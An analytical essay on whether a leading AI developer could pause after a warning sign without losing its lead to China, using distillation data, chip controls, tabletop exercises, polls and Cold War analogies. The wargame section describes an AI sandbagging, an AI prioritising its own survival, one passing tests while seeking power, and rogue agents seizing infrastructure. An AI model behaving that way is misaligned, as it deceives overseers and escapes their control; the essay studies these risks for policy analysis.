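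Chinese developers also benefit unevenly from distilling American models. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while China's large technology companies have plenty from their own services. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says ByteDance's founder reportedly thinks copying can keep closing a gap but will make it hard to overtake. An American pause would therefore slow a company like ByteDance less than the average Chinese developer. Because the leader has to worry about its fastest rival, judging a pause by Chinese developers' average dependence on American models may make it look safer than it is.

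### What changed in late 2026

American companies made distillation harder in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect customers who are collecting answers for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences.

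Even a 90% cut in the messages collected would leave a lot of data. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. A tenth of that is 18 million, more than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice as many examples as DeepSeek used in its experiment. However, matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one.

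Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding ability. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the model's edits and test runs happen largely on the developer's machine, where the developer can record them. Chinese laboratories can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where these laboratories have relied most on US models and come closest to matching them. The defences may therefore be weakest for the skill that matters most in automating AI research, where a race would be most dangerous.

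Chinese companies could not buy top American chips, but they could legally rent them in foreign datacentres. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on such chips in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the Commerce Department had also tightened its rules on these rentals, and datacentres in the region had spare capacity. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips.

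Tom's Hardware forecasts that these measures could widen the gap from between three and six months to as much as nine. Some of that widening would come from the American companies' own progress. An Epoch comparison from the autumn put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, a gap no wider than the average since 2023.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much chip controls could add to the American lead. Halving China's computing power would add 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If China lost all of those chips and replaced none, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would triple to 48, and the lead from computing power alone would rise from 13 months to about 18.

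CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* claims that closing the loopholes fully could produce a lead "measured in years, not months". By the formula, that would require stopping nearly all distillation and removing American chips China already has. The claim also assumes China would not quickly replace those chips. That is plausible for now, because Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs at most 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

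### What each kind of pause would cost

Delaying release reduces the American lead over China the least. Suppose American companies hold models for two months before release, and China is seven months behind their public models and nine months behind their internal ones. The companies then extend the hold to eight months. If China gains nothing from American releases, it stays nine months behind the internal models but is only one month behind the public ones. If China depends completely on those releases, it stays seven months behind the public models and falls to 15 months behind the internal ones.

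China's real dependence is somewhere between these cases, but the internal lead does not shrink in either one, because the Americans keep improving their models. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to maintain that lead and perhaps widen it. The 15 months are close to the maximum, since ChinaTalk thinks China would be only 13 to 14 months behind, measured by public releases, if it could not follow the US at all. Delays could still cost American companies revenue that pays for chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. Delaying release also would not reduce the danger from a system like Agent-4, which was dangerous inside OpenBrain and was never released.

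Limiting the computing power that American companies may use for AI development would shrink their lead. The table applies the formula to such cuts and shows where the lead would settle if the limit stayed in force. One set of results assumes that distillation always closes half the gap that computing power would otherwise leave, and the other assumes that distillation is always equivalent to having four times as many chips.

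| American computing power kept | Ratio to China's | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

Halving American computing power would therefore shorten the lead by 1.6 to 3.3 months. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. A cut of three-quarters could eliminate the lead if distillation helped that much regardless of the gap. Astral Codex Ten puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%, and a 2% loss of computing power would shorten the lead by only about three days.

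The third premise describes a complete halt to capability work. Suppose again that computing power alone would leave China 13 months behind and that copying halves whatever gap remains, which gives the US a lead of 6.5 months. If the US stops for six months, China's own resources reduce the 13 months to seven, and copying halves that to 3.5. The six-month pause therefore shortens the lead by three months, so *c*, the share of each paused month that the leader loses, is one half. The US would lose its whole lead only after a 13-month pause.

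If American defences stopped all copying before the pause, the lead would rise to 13 months, but each month of the pause would then shorten it by a full month because China would no longer be relying on the US. The pause could again last 13 months before China caught up. In this simple model, distillation makes China look closer but doesn't affect how long the US could pause.

But if copying is always worth four times the chips, a pause would use up the 6.5-month lead in 6.5 months, and *c* is one. Copying cannot stay that valuable throughout, because China cannot copy abilities that American models do not have, but it could early in a pause, while Chinese laboratories are still learning from models already on sale. The first months of a pause would then shorten the lead by close to a month each, and later months would shorten it by less. Nobody has tested this, and a leader planning a short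 pause should probably assume a *c* near one.

The third premise is therefore wrong for release delays and overstates the effect of moderate limits on computing power, but it may be about right for the start of a complete halt.

### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that research continues at roughly its present speed. *AI 2027* instead assumes that AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. In two months, OpenBrain therefore makes as much progress as human researchers would make in 50 months, and DeepCent makes 20 months' worth. If neither pauses, OpenBrain's lead grows by 30 months of ordinary research.

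DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago. If OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 throughout those two months, DeepCent is 50 months of ordinary research behind. At its own multiplier of 10, it needs five months to reach OpenBrain's current position. This comparison leaves out gains from additional computing power, which bring the two companies' overall speeds closer together. The table shows how two months under different restrictions on OpenBrain would change the 50-month gap.

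| What OpenBrain does for two months | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 25 times human speed | 50 months | 20 months | 80 months |
| Limits itself to 10 times | 20 months | 20 months | 50 months |
| Does research without AI help | 2 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| Halts algorithmic research | None | 20 months | 30 months |

If OpenBrain is limited to DeepCent's speed, it keeps its lead but gives up the chance to increase it. Banning AI help reduces the lead almost as much as stopping altogether, because human researchers contribute so little compared with the AIs. Even a two-month halt leaves OpenBrain well ahead, although subtracting two calendar months from a two-month lead would leave nothing.

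DeepCent would probably speed up as it advanced, since better models do better research. If its multiplier rose steadily from 10 to 25 as it covered the 50 months of progress, it would catch up in about three months instead of five. OpenBrain would also lose more of its lead by shelving a model than by pausing. In the slowdown ending, it gives up Agent-4 and rebuilds with a weaker system, which helps explain why its lead disappears in about two months.

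There is little sign so far that calendar months have become this misleading. Fist and colleagues report that Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that progress sped up with its Mythos models. Even fully automating AI research might only maintain the present pace if a lack of chips or diminishing returns held it back.

If research does accelerate, China's lag in months will shrink even if China gains no ground. Suppose progress became five times faster in both countries. A capability gap that now takes seven months to cover would take about six weeks, and each month of a complete halt would give China as much progress as five months do now. Officials who looked only at the lag in months would think China had nearly caught up. Reporting the lead in index points would avoid that false impression, but it wouldn't show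 how quickly China could cross the gap.

A rival could close the gap much faster by stealing a model than by doing its own research. Fist and colleagues write that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. A rival that stole an automated researcher would get the leader's abilities at once, though its shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run.

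## What tabletop exercises and surveys show

The leader in an AI race has to decide whether its lead matters more than a warning sign, whether that lead is two months or seven. Evidence about how people make such decisions comes from behavioural experiments, opinion surveys and *tabletop exercises*, which are games where people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. The exercises most closely resemble the decision OpenBrain's committee faces, but the organisers choose how far behind the rival is, and the players don't risk losing a real company or war.

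### The AI Futures Project's games

The games that the AI Futures Project ran while writing *AI 2027* helped shape its plot, and the group has kept running them. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one that used the finished scenario. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included the US President, the White House chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, with AI improving at the pace of *AI 2027*. Dice decided the AI's values, and the result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

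Because dice set the AI's values, the other players can't assume that it is a villain, and they can misread it. In one game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, the player in charge of the AI announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The others were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to give the world a smooth transition. If the West had shut the AI down, it would have lost some of its lead because of what was arguably a false alarm, though developers hardly control an AI that withholds its abilities from them.

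In two later games, the organisers changed which country wanted to stop. In the first, the US had an unusually capable government that was very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the capable and worried government, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

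One player who played in both attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the US could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the takeover risk. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

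These games are evidence against the premise that a rival would not pause, at least when the rival shares the leader's fear of AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether the leader would pause. In the first game, the American government stopped because the organisers had written that inclination into the role, so the result shows what might follow from a pause but not how likely officials are to choose one.

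In the second game, the American companies never received a useful warning. They tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, and the AI passed because it sought power within certain ethical limits. The companies carried on without having to weigh suspicions about the AI against how far behind China was.

*AI 2027* doesn't report how often players slowed down in its games or how far behind their rivals were. The later games can't independently confirm the scenario, because they assume the same speed of AI progress. A group that has only a few rounds before superintelligence may race partly because the organisers left it so little time. The game master also has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected plan works, so the success of a scheme for verifying a pause may depend on one person's quick guess.

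### Intelligence Rising

Results from a longer series of games are more mixed. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players represent governments and technology companies and develop AI over several years of game time.

In the game, every team tries to accumulate AI researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and they make the game's world less stable. American companies and officials often disagree about autonomous weapons, but they reach agreements by trading policy or resources. Countries also repeatedly make international agreements, although these don't always hold. The facilitators concluded that races are destabilising and that cooperation between countries is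 crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

Players who begin as competitors do sometimes make deals, which is evidence against treating a rival's refusal as certain. However, deals are much easier to make in a game, where players can speak to each other directly, have no voters or generals to satisfy, and may have come because they were already interested in AI risk. The evidence also consists of what facilitators noticed and doesn't include a count of games in which a leader paused after a warning. Facilitators probably remember a dramatic collapse better than an agreement that worked without trouble.

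### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's games are shorter and stay closer to how the US government makes decisions. Girven reports that the programme ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since run hundreds, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They often play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis unfolds over two turns and usually gets worse in the second.

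*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence first learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support.

The players' recommendations depended on which danger they thought was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

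All the players had the same report about China's timetable, so the timetable alone can't explain their disagreement. They differed over *R* and *h* in the break-even formula, and over whether a lost lead could be recovered. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an advantage would last. A better answer to that question might change more minds than a more precise estimate of the lag.

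The players in Two Moonshots didn't face OpenBrain's choice, though. They learned of a Chinese programme and an American success, but had no particular evidence that the American system was misaligned. Many of their proposals, such as investing more, relaxing energy rules and giving companies access to classified data, suit a crisis in which the main problem is speed. RAND's summary doesn't give the number of players or groups that favoured each course.

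Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, includes the danger the previous one lacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

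How players wanted to respond to China depended on who they thought had attacked. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which would require forceful moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They didn't think the US could do both.

Clear evidence of lost control led players to see China as a necessary partner instead of a rival. But this evidence was far stronger than a probe result or a safety team's memo. People had died, investigators had identified the cause, and no American company stood to lose its lead by switching the agents off. While the cause was still unknown, the same attack gave some players a reason to prepare for conflict with China, whose help they might soon need. An ambiguous warning could therefore make cooperation harder, especially if officials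 suspect sabotage before they suspect their own systems.

Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former US government officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts, while analysts from RAND and other organisations made up most of the first three. The report is therefore better evidence of how officials and specialists discuss such a crisis together than of what a real Principals Committee would decide. Smith and colleagues were looking for gaps in American plans and capabilities, and did not publish how many players preferred each response.

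Players wanted to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, as any government judging a warning sign would need to, but many pointed out that most of the people who know how to do it work for AI companies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on AI companies in exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members after criminals had used FlowGPT, an invented government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share.

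That exercise had no foreign rival, but the same dependence would matter in a race. A company that wanted to continue could be the government's main source of information about how serious the warning was and how much a pause would shorten the lead.

### Isolating the effect of the lag

Organisers could test the effect of a rival's lag directly by giving every group the same warning about the same system, then telling half the groups that the rival is two months behind and the rest that it is a year behind. If the groups with the closer rival continued more often, the difference in lag would be the most likely reason. Asking players afterwards what changed their minds is less reliable, because people may give the reason that sounds most responsible.

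Such a test would need many groups. Players in a room persuade each other, so a dozen people who reach one decision count as one observation. If all six Two Moonshots groups had chosen to accelerate, the true share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as about 61%, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose 60% of groups would slow down with a rival a year behind, but only 30% with a rival two months behind. Organisers would need about 40 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND has already run enough sessions to show that a test of this size is practical, though filling 80 groups with senior officials would be much harder.

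Laboratory experiments can collect more decisions because each one takes minutes. In the idealised race game mentioned earlier, people who fell behind took more risks, which gives a leader some reason to fear a trailing rival. The game is weaker evidence about the leader's own decision, since OpenBrain has to choose while it is ahead. The participants also didn't have to interpret anything like a safety team's memo.

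An experiment about climate change more closely resembles the problem of an uncertain danger. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of people contribute money to avoid a shared loss, which would occur if the total fell below a threshold. Groups usually contributed enough to avoid the loss when they knew the threshold, but cooperation tended to collapse when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

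A warning sign in AI suggests that a system may be dangerous, but it usually doesn't show the threshold at which more capability would make the system uncontrollable. On this evidence, research that locates the threshold more precisely could do more to encourage restraint than further warnings about how terrible the outcome would be. The comparison is loose, because the participants paid to prevent a loss instead of racing for a prize, and their stakes were small. But unlike players in a tabletop exercise, they risked some of their own earnings.

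### How the question changes public opinion

Polls can reach far more people than tabletop exercises, and in the US they have found strong support for caution. But poll results depend heavily on how the alternatives are worded.

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt to strengthen American competitiveness. They asked respondents to choose between safety rules and speed, and published the results in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). A year earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI regulation, asked voters two questions that mentioned international competition. TIME reported the answers in *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* (2024). The options below are paraphrased.

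| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer of those rules | 80% cautious, 9% fast |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Take a careful approach and keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans cautious |
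| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the American advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% cautious, 23% fast |

The Gallup result is hard to dismiss as the work of a sponsor that wanted Americans to slow down. But its question doesn't mention China, and "more slowly" could mean anything from a week's delay to losing the lead. Some people may also have chosen the cautious option to protect their personal data. A large majority in the same survey thought it important for American AI to be more advanced than other countries' AI. Many respondents evidently wanted both safety rules and a lead, and Gallup didn't ask which they would give up.

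The institute's first question presents caution as a defence against foreign adversaries, which may explain why it had such strong support in both parties. The question that names China has the lowest support for caution in the table, although respondents still preferred the cautious option to the fast one by more than two to one. The cautious option in that question also has the US stopping other countries from building powerful AI, so the drop can't all be attributed to the mention of China. Someone could easily favour American safety rules but doubt that the US could enforce them on China.

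A pollster could settle this cheaply by splitting a sample randomly in half and asking both halves the same question, except that only one version would mention China. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five percentage points. The test would be better if the pollster also described a particular warning sign and said how far behind China was.

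Pollsters can more easily ask who should bear the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only about 5% supported fast development with little regulation. OpenBrain instead requires its doubters to prove their case. Again, though, respondents didn't have to say whether they would still wait for proof of safety if that meant letting China go first.

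All these polls were taken before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when most respondents had never seen this kind of danger in the news. The respondents also wouldn't be the ones making the decision, though the public can still affect it, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions, players discussed how the public might react, but at first they were mainly concerned with preventing panic.

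### AI researchers and Chinese respondents

AI researchers are more divided than the American public. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace et al. (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was which worldwide rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

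The question was about worldwide progress, so respondents could choose a slower rate without imagining China overtaking the US. Their answers are therefore closer to opinions about a coordinated slowdown than about a unilateral one. They also date from late 2023, when the most capable models could do far less of an AI researcher's job than they can now. A researcher who wanted faster progress in 2023 might think differently if a system had just shown signs of deceiving its developers.

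Surveys in China have often measured enthusiasm for AI, which is only indirectly relevant. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Someone who expects AI to be useful may also want their government to stop a system that nobody can control, particularly if the Americans have stopped too. The 44-point gap suggests Beijing would face less public pressure than Washington to slow down, but it can't show how Chinese leaders would answer an American offer to pause.

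## Earlier decisions made under fear of a rival

Governments and engineers have made real decisions of this kind, with far more at stake than players have in an exercise, though never about a machine that might have aims of its own. Four of the five cases below come from twentieth-century wars and arms races. The fifth, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, involved no foreign rival, but it gives the clearest record of how people in a hurry treated an inconclusive warning.

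### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938. The New York Review of Books lists this discovery and evidence about heavy water among the good reasons Allied scientists had to think Germany was ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The Americans did not expect to have their own bombs until 1944.

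Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and that their government would draw the same conclusion from the same physics. But at about the time of his memo, Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. It carried on with modest reactor research. The German scientists misjudged the race too. They believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima as prisoners, according to Bernstein and Cassidy in *Physics Today*.

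British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but wrote that reports of German raw materials and early scientific interest "must be explained away before we can safely disregard" the possibility. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists searching captured German sites, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German materials and the people who had worked with them.

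The Manhattan Project did not slow down when it became evident in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British delegation, was the only scientist who left for that reason. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he said he could see on arrival, in early 1944, that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because the Americans were still far from finished despite an enormous effort and resources almost untouched by the war. He stayed until it was evident that Germany had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

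Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave with him. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He adds that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. They conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the one person who treated the end of the race as a reason to stop could not make that case to his colleagues.

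This warning was partly the news that the rival had dropped out and partly a fear about what would follow. Unlike with Agent-4, nobody had found a fault in the bomb itself. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, told Rotblat that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. At a dinner in March 1944, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The project had acquired new purposes before it lost its first one, much as OpenBrain's leaders find a second reason to continue once DeepCent falls back. The new purposes were not necessarily bad, since the United States was still at war with Japan and its commanders were planning an invasion they expected to be terrible. But those in charge do not seem to have asked whether a project begun to deter Hitler should continue once Germany was no longer a rival.

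### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build a far more powerful one. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members who signed its opinions wanted to make that effort. The bomb could release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, and its power had no natural upper limit. Six of the members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide".

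These six also answered the objection that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would produce one within a decade. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians used a hydrogen bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb. In the same report, the committee called for more production of atomic material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield.

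The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test. According to the technical part of the report, nobody could know whether a design worked without exploding one, so a country that cheated would have had to either reveal itself by testing or rely on an untested bomb.

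The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. In another interview held by the National Security Archive, the weapons physicist Herbert York recalled the majority view that the Russians would surely build a hydrogen bomb if it was possible, and that nobody could imagine living in a world where only they had it.

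Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, drafted the paper on which the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb rested. Decades later, he described the last stages of that decision in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. Secretary of State Dean Acheson spent an hour and a half with Oppenheimer and afterwards asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" On 31 January 1950, Acheson and two colleagues took their recommendation to President Truman, who asked only, "Can the Russians do this?" They agreed that the Russians could, and Truman said, "We'll go ahead." When David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to present the opposing case, Truman cut him off. Arneson thought that Truman had made up his mind long before and would have gone ahead whatever his advisers said.

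Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb without asking how soon. The answer would have been yes whether they needed three years or fifteen, although fifteen would have left years for the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted. The officials had at least divided the decision into steps, and Arneson's paper recommended work towards a test and left production for later. But according to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, so this halfway position lasted about five weeks. In public, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) said that the work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved".

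The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. On 12 August 1953, less than four years after the committee's report, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that American analysts found had involved both fission and thermonuclear reactions. Its design was more limited than the one the committee had feared, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the unlimited kind in November 1955. Truman's advisers were therefore right about what the Russians could do, and the committee's figure of a decade was too optimistic. That did not settle whether the United States should have pursued the bomb, and York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct to oppose the programme.

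### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, traces the alarm to the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight that began in the summer of 1957. It says that the official estimates of 1957–60 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency might be expected to say this, but the Soviet successes were real. The Soviet Union had launched an intercontinental missile first, but Americans could infer little from that about how many it could deploy.

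Concern in the White House and Congress led the CIA to schedule three major estimates for late 1959. The agency's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) says they gave a realistic date for the first Soviet deployments, and that two of them counted launchers, which mattered more than the total number of missiles. The numbers were still badly wrong. One estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

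The warning was that the belief about the rival might be false. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational missile site, its test range at Tyuratam, and briefed the director of the CIA. In response, the agency set up a permanent group to examine every suspected location. The public argument continued through the presidential election that autumn. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, a firm believer in the missile gap, went through satellite photographs themselves in January 1961 and found no Soviet launchers, which were large and easy to spot.

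In September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) officially corrected the estimate, with a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The projection for that summer had been roughly six to twenty times too high. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later admitted that his first long-range missile had been only "a symbolic counterthreat", according to Weapons and Warfare.

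The Soviet Union was still dangerous. The same estimate found strong support for the existing figures on medium-range missiles, the kind that threatened Europe. The Soviet intercontinental force also grew, and a later estimate published by the State Department put it at 105 to 120 launchers in operation by October 1963. That was still fewer than analysts in 1959 had expected it to have more than two years before that date. The United States had time to find out how large the Soviet force would be, but its own build-up no longer depended on the answer, and it went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman.

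### Biological weapons

Only one of the five decisions was to stop. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. Over three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile and continued only defensive research.

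Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme even though, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, it had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. One official reason was that such weapons were unpredictable. This is about the closest that officials in any of these arms programmes came to worrying that the weapon itself might not do what its owners wanted. The United States also gave up very little deterrence, since it kept its nuclear weapons. Nixon therefore already had another means of retaliation, as in the situation Oppenheimer's committee had described twenty years earlier.

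Three years later the Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and production of these weapons, and the Soviet Union became one of the treaty's three official custodians. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, excerpted by vipulmb (2012), describes how Soviet leaders then secretly broke the treaty and expanded their research. The convention had no inspectors, and germ research gives off no signal comparable to that of a nuclear test, so the check Fermi and Rabi had relied on was missing.

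The Soviet Union promised to stop developing biological weapons and then expanded its program, which supports the premise that a rival would not pause. The episode is also evidence that a great power can stop alone while its rival is close. Nixon renounced American biological weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, when the Soviet Union already had advanced ones.

### Challenger

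NASA called off a launch of the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 27 January 1986, and the forecast for the next day was much colder than for any earlier flight. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. They recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

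The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, as saying that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed signs of "things going in the wrong direction", far outside the company's experience. NASA found Thiokol's recommendation against the flight unacceptable and asked for a reassessment, with more data showing that temperature in itself was a more serious problem than the company had said. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. According to the Online Ethics Center, the vice-president of engineering, whose engineers had persuaded him to recommend against the flight, reversed himself under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

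The company later explained that its engineers "could not prove that it was unsafe to fly" below 53 degrees. That was true, because no shuttle had flown in such cold and nobody had flight data that could have proved it. The engineers saw this lack of experience as a reason to wait, but their managers ended up treating it as a gap in the engineers' case.

The Rogers Commission also found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the 53-degree recommendation, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers gave in. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Officials who rely on a company to tell them how worried its engineers are could find themselves in the same position, as the players in RAND's and the European exercises did.

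### The burden of proof

The Challenger case is the clearest example of the burden of proof being reversed. Over one evening, a rule that engineers must show a launch is safe became a rule that they must show it is dangerous. Nobody announced the change, and some of those involved may not have noticed it.

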